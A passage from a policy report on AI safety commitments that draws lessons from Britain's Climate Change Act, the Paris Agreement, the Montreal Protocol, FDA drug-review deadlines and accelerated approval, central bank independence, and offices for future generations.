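5. The Committee reports to Parliament on progress every June, and the government must reply by October 15.

Ministers who set a budget twelve years ahead will probably have left office before it begins, so they can easily set an ambitious one that their successors will be tempted to abandon, a problem known as time inconsistency. The Act therefore also gives ministers duties that fall due while they are still in office, such as publishing policies and replying to the Committee.

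Ministers can loosen an existing budget only if circumstances have changed significantly, and they must take the Committee's advice first. The coalition government of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats set the budget for 2023 to 2027, but some ministers thought it too strict, so the government agreed to review it in 2014. The Committee advised that circumstances had not changed enough to justify a looser budget, and the government left it alone.

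The UK's Climate Change Act does not fine ministers who miss a carbon budget, but campaigners can take them to court. In July 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's net zero strategy was unlawful, partly because officials had not told the minister how much each policy would contribute. Officials estimated that the policies they had quantified would deliver about 95 percent of the cuts needed for the 2033 to 2037 budget. The government wrote a new plan, which the court also found unlawful in May 2024. The judges required ministers to revise their plans but did not order any particular cut in emissions.

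### Did the Act reduce emissions?

Britain met its first three carbon budgets. The figures below are in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that expresses other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

| Period | Budget | Official total | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 3,018 | 2,982 | 1% |
| 2013–2017 | 2,782 | 2,398 | 14% |
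| 2018–2022 | 2,544 | 2,153 | 15% |

The Act only partly explains why the government met its carbon budgets. The financial crisis of 2008 cut industrial output just as the first budget began, and the pandemic cut travel during the third. Changes in accounting also made the budgets easier to meet. The Committee concluded in 2024 that most of the surplus in the third budget came from factors other than climate policy.

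Emissions had also been falling for years before the Act. By 2008 they were about a fifth below their 1990 level, largely because power companies had switched from coal to gas. By 2024 they were about 54 percent below it. Much of the later fall also came from burning less coal, and European air pollution rules forced some of the coal plants to close.

There is better evidence that the Act influenced policy. Gransaull, Rhodes and Fairbrother (2023) cite earlier studies that found the Act was a key contributor to Britain's emissions cuts, mainly because it sped up the move to cleaner electricity. The Committee's recommendations helped shape a 2013 reform of the electricity market, which offered wind farms and other low-carbon generators stable prices under long contracts. A company that builds a wind farm has to recover its costs over decades, so it benefits from knowing roughly what governments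 will want in the 2030s.

For *The impact of strategic climate legislation*, Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2021) interviewed people involved in British climate policy about the Climate Change Act. Most thought the Act had made policy better informed and more forward-looking, and they agreed that it had set a clear long-term direction. They disagreed about whether it protected enough against political backsliding. Such interviews are good evidence of how officials and campaigners work, but weaker evidence of the Act's effect on emissions, since nobody can observe what Britain would have emitted without it.

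Other countries have copied the design. *Supplemental evidence on the impact of climate framework laws* (2024), which covers Germany, Ireland and New Zealand, found that these laws improved coordination within government and that independent advisers gave policymakers credible information. Its claim that the advisers "are expected to help drive" climate ambition was more tentative.

### The pledge to repeal the Act

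The Act has lost the cross-party support it began with. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it if her party wins a majority at the next general election. Ward (2025), in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*, disputes her case for repeal. In July 2026 she vowed to exclude former MPs and would-be candidates who support net zero policies (Barber, 2026, *Kemi Badenoch criticised for vowing to purge former Tory MPs*). Her energy plans of October 2026 combine support for renewables and nuclear power with more drilling for fossil fuels and fewer environmental regulations (Holder, 2026, *'Energy is growth': Kemi Badenoch touts plans for all-of-the-above energy strategy*).

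A later Parliament can repeal any British law. The next election is not due until 2029, but the prospect of repeal may discourage investment in projects such as wind farms before then.

Badenoch argued that the Act had imposed costs on Britain without reducing global emissions. Her objection is mainly about what other countries do, so it fits the explanation based on competition at least as well as the one based on time horizons.

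A government can also keep the Act but weaken the policies meant to achieve its target. In September 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak postponed a ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035. Labour later restored the 2030 date. The 2050 target stayed in place throughout, but carmakers had to plan for two different deadlines within two years.

### The Paris Agreement's five-year cycle

The Paris Agreement of 2015 applies a looser version of the same idea to nearly every country. Its goal is to keep global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each country writes its own plan for cutting emissions and must submit a new one every five years. Each new plan is supposed to be more ambitious than the last. About two years before each round of plans, governments assess their collective progress in a global stocktake.

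The first global stocktake under the Paris Agreement ended in 2023, and countries' plans for 2035 were due in February 2025. The second stocktake will end in late 2028, ahead of the next plans in 2030. Countries are legally required to submit plans, but each chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it.

Dunne (2025), in *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges*, found that only 13 of the 195 parties to the Paris Agreement submitted their 2035 plans by the deadline of February 10, 2025. The rest produced 83 percent of global emissions. IISD's *15 of 195 Parties to Paris Agreement Meet Deadline* counts two more. One of the 15 was the United States, whose plan President Biden had submitted in December 2024, a month before Trump took office and ordered the country out of the agreement. Submitting a plan on time is therefore a poor guide to whether a country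 will carry it out.

By September 2025, 64 parties had submitted or announced a plan, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2025). The total had reached 113 by November 9, the day before the COP30 summit opened in Brazil, as Mongabay India's *As global emissions start to drop* (2025) reports. Governments seem to have been more worried about arriving at a summit without a plan than about missing the formal deadline, although some may have just needed the extra time. A year later, the total was 167, according to a draft decision for the next summit in Turkey, the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). Governments at that summit failed to agree on its planned "pact", according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

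Countries will fall well short of the 1.5°C goal even if they carry out all their new plans. According to the latest annual assessment by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), summarised in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), the plans would cut global emissions by 11 to 15 percent between 2025 and 2035. Keeping peak warming to about 1.7 or 1.8°C and bringing it back down to 1.5°C by 2100 would require a 45 percent cut. Current commitments put the world on course for about 2.6°C this century, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026).

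UNEP also had to change how it measures the emissions gap, because it is no longer possible to limit warming to 1.5°C without first going well above it. The text reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) puts the 2035 gap at 16 billion tonnes, more than a quarter of the world's 2025 emissions. The old measure, which assumed that countries would start cutting emissions in 2020, would have put it at 25 billion. Most of the difference comes from replacing a goal that governments had already missed.

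The world has made progress since 2015, when some projections showed warming of more than 4°C. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 and have grown by 0.8 percent a year since 2016. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions, but wind and solar power have also grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts. It is hard to say how much of this progress would have happened without the Paris Agreement.

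### Will the science be ready for the 2028 stocktake?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. Its 2013 and 2014 reports helped inform the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement, as Keating (2026) explains in *Q&A*, an article for Carbon Brief. Work on its seventh assessment began in July 2023. Governments agreed in January 2024 to publish the final summary in 2029, but they have not agreed when to publish the three main reports that come before it. They failed for the sixth time to agree on those dates at a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 (Keating, 2026).

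The Addis Ababa meeting narrowed the choice to four timetables, which Bomzan (2026) sets out in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*.

| Option | Climate science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

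The technical part of the stocktake ends in June 2028, and the political part ends at a summit late that year. Even on the fastest timetables, only the first report would be ready in time for the technical work, though the other two could still reach ministers before the summit.

Many developed countries, small island states and the poorest countries want all three reports in 2028. According to Jayanta Basu's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026), Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted. They argue that a slower timetable would protect scientific rigour and let more countries take part. Their concern is reasonable because the IPCC chose the authors only in August 2025, and a country with few climate scientists needs time to review thousands of pages. Saudi Arabia and Russia may also have less interest in a well-informed stocktake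 because they sell oil and gas, though that motive does not explain Kenya's position.

Jim Skea, who chairs the IPCC, had warned that the reports could be ready for the 2028 stocktake only if governments agreed on a timetable by the end of 2026. On December 4 they agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until their next meeting in person. Unless Skea was too pessimistic, the reports will be too late for that stocktake. Reports published in 2029 could still inform the national plans due in 2030, but the next stocktake will not end until 2033.

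### How the Montreal Protocol tightens its own rules

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, makes this kind of dispute less likely by requiring expert panels to report at least every four years. Governments then use the findings to review the treaty's controls.

If the evidence points to a worse problem than before, governments can tighten the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers. If they try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developed and the developing countries voting. The new limits normally take effect six months after governments are formally notified. They bind every party, including any that voted against them, and no national parliament has to ratify them.

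The original treaty required developed countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 governments agreed to stop using them almost entirely by 2000. In 1992, five years after signing the treaty, they brought the date for developed countries forward to 1996.

Adding a new chemical takes much longer, because it requires an amendment that binds only the countries that ratify it. In 2009, governments first proposed using the treaty to control hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. They agreed to do so in 2016, the amendment took effect in 2019, and the United States ratified it only in 2022.

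The Montreal Protocol's success had other causes besides its quick procedure. Only a few companies made CFCs, and they soon had substitutes to sell. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join, and richer countries paid poorer ones to switch. Fossil fuels are much harder to replace, and under the Paris Agreement a majority of countries cannot tighten another country's target.

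### Reversals in Australia and the United States

Australia introduced a carbon price in July 2012, starting at 23 Australian dollars a tonne. Julia Gillard, the Labor prime minister, had said before the 2010 election that there would be no carbon tax under her government, so many voters saw the policy as a broken promise. It raised electricity bills immediately, while most of its benefits were decades away. Tony Abbott led the conservative opposition to victory in September 2013 on a pledge to abolish the carbon price, and Parliament repealed it in July 2014.

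Some of the institutions created alongside the carbon price outlasted it. Parliament had created the Climate Change Authority, an advisory body, and the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a public investor, by statute. Abbott wanted to abolish both but could not get the Senate's agreement. The Climate Commission, which informed the public about climate science, was not established by statute, and Abbott's government closed it the day after taking office.

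The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, but countries could not give notice until the agreement had been in force for three years, and a withdrawal took effect a year after notice. The United States therefore left on November 4, 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost, and rejoined under Biden the following February. The three-year restriction had expired by Trump's second term, so the withdrawal he ordered on his first day in office, in January 2025, took effect a year later.

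A slow exit process can therefore keep a country in a treaty until a hostile government is gone, but only if the notice period is long compared with a term of office. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) estimated that the second US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would cancel about 0.1°C of the reduction in projected warming. In January 2026 Trump also ordered the country to leave the 1992 UN climate convention. Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president who wanted to return would have to rejoin both.

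### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Climate targets have a common unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide, which causes the same warming whoever emits it. Scientists have measured the gas in the air continuously since 1958, and most rich countries have emissions records going back to 1990. The Climate Change Committee can therefore tell Parliament every year whether Britain is on track to meet its targets.

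AI risk has no unit comparable to tonnes of emissions, because computing power is an unreliable guide to what a system can do and test results are often ambiguous. A committee on AI safety could still publish its judgment every year, but a government that disliked the judgment could dispute it more easily than a judgment about emissions.

A carbon budget set twelve years ahead also assumes that people will understand the problem in much the same way when the budget begins. A limit on AI written twelve years ago would probably have addressed the wrong thing, because researchers had not yet invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

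Emissions cause damage gradually, so a country that misses one carbon budget can partly make up for it in the next. But a single accident with a very capable AI model might do harm that no later restraint could reverse.

Carney's diagnosis may not fit AI either, because he was describing harms that arrive after today's leaders have gone. If the heads of the frontier labs are right about how soon very powerful models will arrive, many current politicians and executives will still be in their jobs when the consequences come.

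## What do drug-approval deadlines and promised follow-up trials show?

The consequences of a drug approval usually emerge within a few years, so drug regulation is closer to AI in pace than climate policy is. In the United States, a company normally tests a new drug on a small group of people for safety, then on a few hundred patients to find the right dose, and then in large trials against a placebo or an existing treatment. The company sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which may approve the drug, refuse it or ask for more evidence. The company cannot legally sell the drug without approval. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency physicians, explains that the FDA judges the company's trial reports and does not test drugs itself.

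Since 1992 the FDA has promised companies a decision by a target date and has let some companies sell a drug and prove its benefit later.

### Deadlines for the regulator

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs. In return, the agency agreed to targets for how quickly it would decide on each application. The law lasts five years at a time. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates new targets with the industry and Congress votes on the result, according to *What's New in PDUFA VIII* (2026), a summary by the biotechnology trade association BIO.

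By 2008 the FDA aimed to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. Company fees paid for about half of its spending on new drug reviews. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* points out that no law requires the agency to meet these targets. The agency can also meet them by refusing a drug instead of approving it. But if the FDA often missed its targets, it would be in a weak position when it next negotiated with the companies that fund it.

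Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, asked whether the deadlines affected the FDA's judgment. They examined approvals from 1950 to 2005 and found that, once the deadlines existed, many approvals came in the last weeks before them. Among drugs submitted since 1993, those approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of a new black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind, compared with those approved at other times. These estimates were very imprecise, with a plausible range for withdrawals of 1.3 to 27.8.

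The FDA objected that the data contained errors. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings, but replied that the agency's own records were missing many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the corrected data, 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 5 percent of 226 other drugs. The original figures were 14 and 3 percent.

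The correction narrowed the gap but did not close it. The revised percentages imply that about 13 near-deadline drugs and 11 others had safety problems. If the near-deadline drugs had been as safe as the rest, about four of them would have had problems, so the finding depends on roughly nine drugs.

Drugs approved just before a deadline may also have been riskier to begin with. Reviewers can approve a clearly safe drug early, while a difficult application is more likely to take until the deadline. Drugs approved near the deadline could therefore prove less safe even if nobody rushed.

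Later studies found similar patterns. Downing and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Drugs approved near their deadlines had safety events at 1.9 times the rate of the others. Drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer events than average, which suggests that a fast review is not dangerous in itself and that easy cases tend to finish early. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that approvals in several countries surged in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays. Patients had more serious side effects from the drugs approved in those surges. A drug's difficulty is a less obvious explanation for this pattern, because it has little to do with the calendar.

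The evidence is strong that deadlines bunch approvals together, and fairly strong that drugs approved near a deadline have more safety problems later. It is less certain that the deadlines cause those problems. A recent review of research on FDA decisions, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, describes only a "potential link".

Patients also gained from faster reviews. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) puts the current median at 12 months for standard drugs and 8 for priority ones. It also reports that about 70 percent of new medicines now reach the United States first, whereas 70 percent reached other countries first in 1992. The Chamber is a business lobby and credits the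 user-fee law for all of these gains, although larger budgets alone might have achieved some of them.

Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access under the law had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs approved under the law and later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. The deadlines could therefore have been worthwhile even if they led to some bad approvals.

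The FDA has no competitors, so competition cannot explain why the timing of its decisions changed when target dates were introduced. Its reviewers face an immediate target, while a drug's safety problems may not appear for years. An AI lab's release date can put similar pressure on its testers, some of whom have had only days to examine a model. The lab also has a financial interest in the outcome, unlike the FDA's reviewers.

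### Approve now, prove later

Some patients cannot wait for a full set of trials. Under accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992 during the AIDS epidemic, a company can sell a drug for a serious illness based on an early indicator that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For a cancer drug, the indicator is often how many patients' tumours shrink, which doctors can measure within months. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients live longer or feel better. More than one in ten new drug approvals since 1992 have used this route, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*.

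Once the drug is on sale, the company already has the revenue, and the trial will cost money and might show that the drug does not work. This change in incentives is a clear case of time inconsistency. But some delays are not the company's fault, because patients who can get a drug from their doctor have less reason to join a trial that might give them a placebo.

In *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022), the inspector general of the US health department counted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and the end of 2021. For 104 of them, the company had not finished its confirmatory trials. In 35 of those cases, at least one trial was past its original completion date, and the longest delay was nearly twelve years. Between 2018 and 2021, the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion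 on drugs with overdue trials.

Finished trials often failed to show that patients benefited. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) looked at 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, so each had more than five years of follow-up.

| Position after more than five years | Number of uses | Share |
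|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 29 | 63% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
| Still unresolved | 7 | 15% |

Only 20 of the 46 had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life in a confirmatory trial, so at least nine of the conversions must have relied on other evidence. The FDA often accepted evidence that a drug delayed tumour growth, which does not always mean that patients live longer. Some drugs may have had benefits that the trials missed, for instance because patients in the comparison group switched to the new drug when their cancer got worse.

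Removing a drug that fails its trial can also be slow. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large trial found no benefit in 2019, and the agency proposed withdrawing the drug the next year. The manufacturer contested the proposal, and Makena stayed on the market until April 2023. But for cancer drugs, Liu and colleagues found that the typical time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the period they studied.

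### The 2022 reform

Congress tried to reduce delays in confirmatory trials with a law passed in December 2022. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. It must set conditions for the trial by the date of approval, which can include enrolment targets and a completion date. The company must then report on progress about every six months. The law also created a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug if the company does not pursue the trial diligently or the trial fails.

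This commitment device works mainly by changing the order of events. A company that has already recruited patients and hospitals has paid much of the trial's cost before it earns anything from the drug. The FDA also makes its demand while it can still refuse approval, when the company has the most reason to cooperate.

The FDA soon used this leverage. In March 2024 it refused to approve Regeneron's lymphoma drug odronextamab. The company said the only obstacle was that its confirmatory trials had begun testing doses but had not started the part meant to confirm the drug's benefit. In January 2025 the agency proposed a definition of "under way" that included a realistic completion date and some enrolled patients.

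The reform is too recent for a fair comparison with the older approvals. Even a trial that starts on time can take years, and the FDA may decide that a particular drug's trial does not need to start early.

### Aducanumab

Before the reform, the best-known dispute over accelerated approval concerned aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the company Biogen sold as Aduhelm.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
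| March 2019 | Biogen stops two large trials because an early analysis predicts failure |
| October 2019 | After analysing more data, Biogen reports that a high dose slowed decline in one trial but not the other |
| November 2020 | Ten of eleven FDA advisers reject the positive trial as primary evidence that the drug works; one is uncertain |
| June 2021 | The FDA grants accelerated approval and sets a February 2030 deadline for the final report on a new trial |
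| April 2022 | Medicare limits coverage to patients in approved clinical trials |
| January 2024 | Biogen announces that it will stop selling the drug and end the new trial |

The FDA based its approval on the drug's ability to clear amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Whether clearing it would help patients was still in dispute. The FDA usually agrees with its advisers, and when it disagrees it is usually more cautious than they are, according to *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*. In this case it was less cautious, and three advisers resigned in protest.

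Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year and could have sold the drug for almost nine years before it had to report the trial's results. Medicare's decision removed most of the drug's market, so the public insurer did more than the drug regulator to limit sales while the evidence was incomplete. Biogen said it dropped aducanumab to concentrate on other Alzheimer's treatments, not because of concerns about its safety or effectiveness. The company also ended the trial, so nobody will learn from it whether the drug worked.

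Eisai and Biogen had already completed a trial of a similar drug, lecanemab, in about 1,800 patients when the FDA granted it accelerated approval in January 2023. The drug modestly slowed decline in the trial, and the FDA converted the approval to a regular one in July. The difference between six months and nine years came almost entirely from when the companies started the large trial.

### Priority vouchers

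In June 2025 the FDA announced a voucher programme that promised some companies a decision within one or two months. Its then commissioner, Marty Makary, created the programme without new legislation. The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists five ways for a drug to qualify, including meeting a large medical need, lowering costs and moving manufacturing to the United States. The FDA says its standards for safety and effectiveness stay the same.

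Critics doubted that reviewers could apply those standards so quickly. Peter Stein, a former head of the agency's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* (Perrone, 2026) describes the review of an Eli Lilly obesity pill. The FDA normally spends 60 days checking that an application is complete, but Lilly asked for one week and they agreed on two weeks. A person involved in the review said some chemistry data seemed to be missing and that a senior official told reviewers they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound.

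Public health experts, industry and agency staff feared political interference, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA's Drug Review Process* (2026). Some companies received vouchers as they agreed to cut prices at President Trump's request. The consumer group CSPI (2026) says the FDA set out its selection criteria only in January 2026, after choosing 18 of the 22 drugs.

The deadlines were flexible when reviewers found problems. Reuters reported that the FDA delayed one decision by more than a month after reports of side effects, including a death, and another by two weeks over doubts about the trial data. But *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026) mentions several reports that in February the agency planned bonuses for staff who made faster decisions. Bonuses would add to the pressure to finish on time.

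Makary left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no new vouchers since. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, relays a report that the agency has shelved the programme, but the health department says it continues. Dan Troy, a former FDA lawyer, had predicted the programme's weakness in January, telling Perrone, "If you live by the press release then you die by the press release." By contrast, the user-fee targets have a basis in statute and have lasted through six presidencies.

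The FDA has approved 12 of the 22 voucher drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual. It is too early to say whether they are less safe. If 5 percent of drugs normally develop severe problems and 15 percent of rushed drugs do, 12 drugs would produce about one case at the lower rate and two at the higher. Chance could easily account for that difference.

### The next user-fee renewal

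The current user-fee law expires on September 30, 2027. The FDA published its proposed terms for the following five years in August 2026 and must send them to Congress by January 15, 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). The proposal keeps the existing review timelines. It would let the agency extend a deadline once, by three months, so that a company can correct problems found in a factory inspection, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026).

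Independent assessors would also study how the FDA conducts first reviews. Their interim report is due in March 2030. If the next round of talks begins as early as this one did, the report would be due a few months beforehand, so negotiators could use the findings. But the study's main aim is to reduce avoidable refusals, missed targets and extensions. It might not examine whether drugs approved close to a deadline harm more patients later.

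The industry gets far more contact with the regulator during the talks than anyone else does. The FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page lists more than 50 sessions with companies between early November 2025 and early January 2026, mostly in small working groups, and three with patient groups and other outsiders. In April, consumer groups raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and researchers' access to data (FDA (2026)). A fixed renewal date forces everyone to reconsider the rules, but the best-organised participants may gain the most.

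### Would drug-style licensing suit AI?

Several people have proposed licensing AI models as the FDA licenses drugs. Sam Altman told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke a licence. In *Safe Before Sale* (2023), Stein and Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued for putting the burden of proof on developers and checking models at several stages of development. They thought the FDA's power came mainly from its ability to demand evidence before sale.

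Licensing would bind every company selling in the country, and the regulator could refuse permission when a company most wants it. The record of accelerated approval suggests that this leverage weakens quickly after release. If drug companies are years late with trials a regulator has ordered, an AI lab is unlikely to be more punctual with tests it has only promised.

Critics argue that licensing would be unenforceable or would protect the largest companies. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made both objections in *Licensing Is Neither Feasible Nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023). As training becomes cheaper, more people can build a capable model without a licence. If only a few companies can afford a licence, a flaw in one model could affect a large share of users.

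Patients can also die because approval is slow. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, an opinion article, cites the economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 finding that a law requiring proof of effectiveness had delayed new drugs without measurably improving safety. It also argues that regulators should accept much weaker evidence for drugs that treat fatal illnesses. For pancreatic cancer, it favours accepting about a 24 to 28 percent chance of approving an ineffective drug, instead of the usual 2.5 percent. The same reasoning could justify strict rules for AI, since a dangerous model may harm people who never chose to use it.

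Carpenter, who led the 2008 study of FDA deadlines, has doubts about copying the agency to regulate AI. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell point out that it is hard to define the product a licence would cover. Unlike a drug, which is a fixed substance with a stated use, a general-purpose AI model has no single use, and its abilities can change after release. Doctors can count how many patients recover or die after taking a drug, but AI regulators don't know in advance all the kinds of harm to test for. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that less demanding AI rules could help governments develop the necessary tests first.

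Drug-review timelines would also be hard to apply to AI models. A drug may sell for decades, and patents protect its maker from copies for part of that time, so a ten-month review delays only a small part of its commercial life. Even the six-month priority target would last about as long as two of OpenAI's recent release cycles. A licensing agency could review only major changes, or approve some changes in advance, as the FDA already does for certain medical devices that contain AI. The agency would have to decide which changes are major, and that question has already caused disputes over the labs' own policies. A minimum period of access for outside testers would be less demanding than a full licence.

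A licence to sell would also come too late for dangers that arise during internal tests, such as the attack on Hugging Face. US drug law addresses a similar problem: before a company first gives an experimental drug to people, it must submit its plans to the FDA and wait 30 days in case the agency objects. A comparable rule for AI would have to cover training and internal use, and inspectors would need access to the labs to enforce it.

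## Which arrangements can keep a safety commitment both binding and current?

The FDA has leverage over drug companies because they can't sell a drug without its approval, but its reviews are slow by the standards of AI. Whatever makes a promise hard to withdraw tends to make it hard to update too. Requiring a regulator's consent to change tests would stop a lab from quietly dropping an inconvenient one, but would also keep it from quickly replacing one that is no longer adequate for its models.

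Four questions help compare arrangements: who can cancel the commitment, how fast it can change, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach. A company's own safety framework can change quickly but does poorly on the other three. A statute with a numerical threshold is hard to cancel but may be out of date within a few years. Many proposals try to avoid this trade-off by separating a commitment's aim, which changes slowly, from its methods, which experts can revise.

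### Delegation to an independent body

Central banks are the best-studied example. A government that controls interest rates is tempted to promise low inflation and then let it rise, because surprise inflation briefly boosts employment. People learn to expect this, so the country gets inflation without the extra jobs. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does but still cares about employment.

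A simplified version of Rogoff's model shows why the banker should not be a zealot. Society's loss in a given year is

loss = (y − k)² + π²

where π is inflation, y is how far output is above its normal level, and k is the higher output that the government would like. Output depends on surprise inflation and on random shocks, u, such as a jump in oil prices:

y = π − expected π + u

The banker minimises the same loss but multiplies π² by a weight, w. Average inflation is then k/w, and a share w/(1 + w) of each shock reaches output. The table sets k to 1 and the variance of the shocks to 4.

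| Banker's weight on inflation | Average inflation | Share of a shock that reaches output | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as society) | 1 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 67% | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 91% | 4.3 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 100% | 5.0 |

An unlimited weight amounts to a rigid rule, which in this example is worse than no commitment, though it would be better if the variance of the shocks were below 2. The more often circumstances change unexpectedly, the more discretion the independent body needs. AI has produced many surprises, so the same reasoning supports a body with a firm aim and some freedom over its methods.

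In Britain, the government sets the inflation target, and a Bank of England committee normally sets interest rates eight times a year. The Treasury can overrule the committee in extreme circumstances, but Parliament must approve this within 28 days. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to explain why in a public letter.

The arrangement depends on monthly inflation figures. Without such a measure, an AI safety agency could neglect its job for longer before anyone noticed.

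An agency also needs protection from the government of the day. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models by statute, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. CAISI, the federal center that tests frontier models, has no statutory basis. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

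Delegation reduces voters' control over policy. Republicans promised in 2024 to repeal Biden's executive order, and a well-protected agency might have kept its rules in force after voters chose the party that opposed them. A departing government could also use the same protection to lock in weak rules. The British arrangement reduces this problem by letting elected politicians set the aim. Aims and methods are harder to separate in AI, because deciding how much risk to accept and who may use a powerful model is both a political and a technical choice.

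Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants to keep more of the work in Congress through a joint committee modelled on one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. Such a committee could build expertise over several terms, but a new majority could change its direction at once.

### Offices for future generations

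Three countries have set up offices to represent people who cannot yet vote, and two of those offices lost their independence within a few years.

Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001. Its head, the retired judge Shlomo Shoham, could demand information from ministries and give an opinion on bills that would affect later generations. Preparing an opinion took time, so in practice he could delay a bill. Some members of parliament complained about the commission's cost and its interference in their work. When Shoham's term ended in 2006, parliament did not appoint a successor, and it later removed the office from the law.

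Hungary's commissioner, who took office in 2008, could investigate complaints about environmental harm and take some cases to court. The party that won a two-thirds majority in 2010 wrote a new constitution. In January 2012 the commissioner became a deputy to a general human rights commissioner, with fewer powers to act alone.

Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. The commissioner can review a public body and recommend changes but can't block anything. The body must take all reasonable steps to follow the recommendations unless it has a good reason not to or chooses an alternative, and it must publish its response. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, publicly opposed a new motorway near Newport, which the Welsh government rejected in 2019. The government cited the road's cost and environmental damage, so it is hard to tell how much Howe's opposition mattered.

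The Welsh office may have lasted because it poses little threat to anyone. It also faced no change of governing party in its first ten years, when Labour led every Welsh government. Hungary's office closed after a change of government, while Israel's parliament ended its office just by leaving the only post empty. An AI safety body with several members on overlapping terms would be harder to close that way, though not impossible.

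### External auditors

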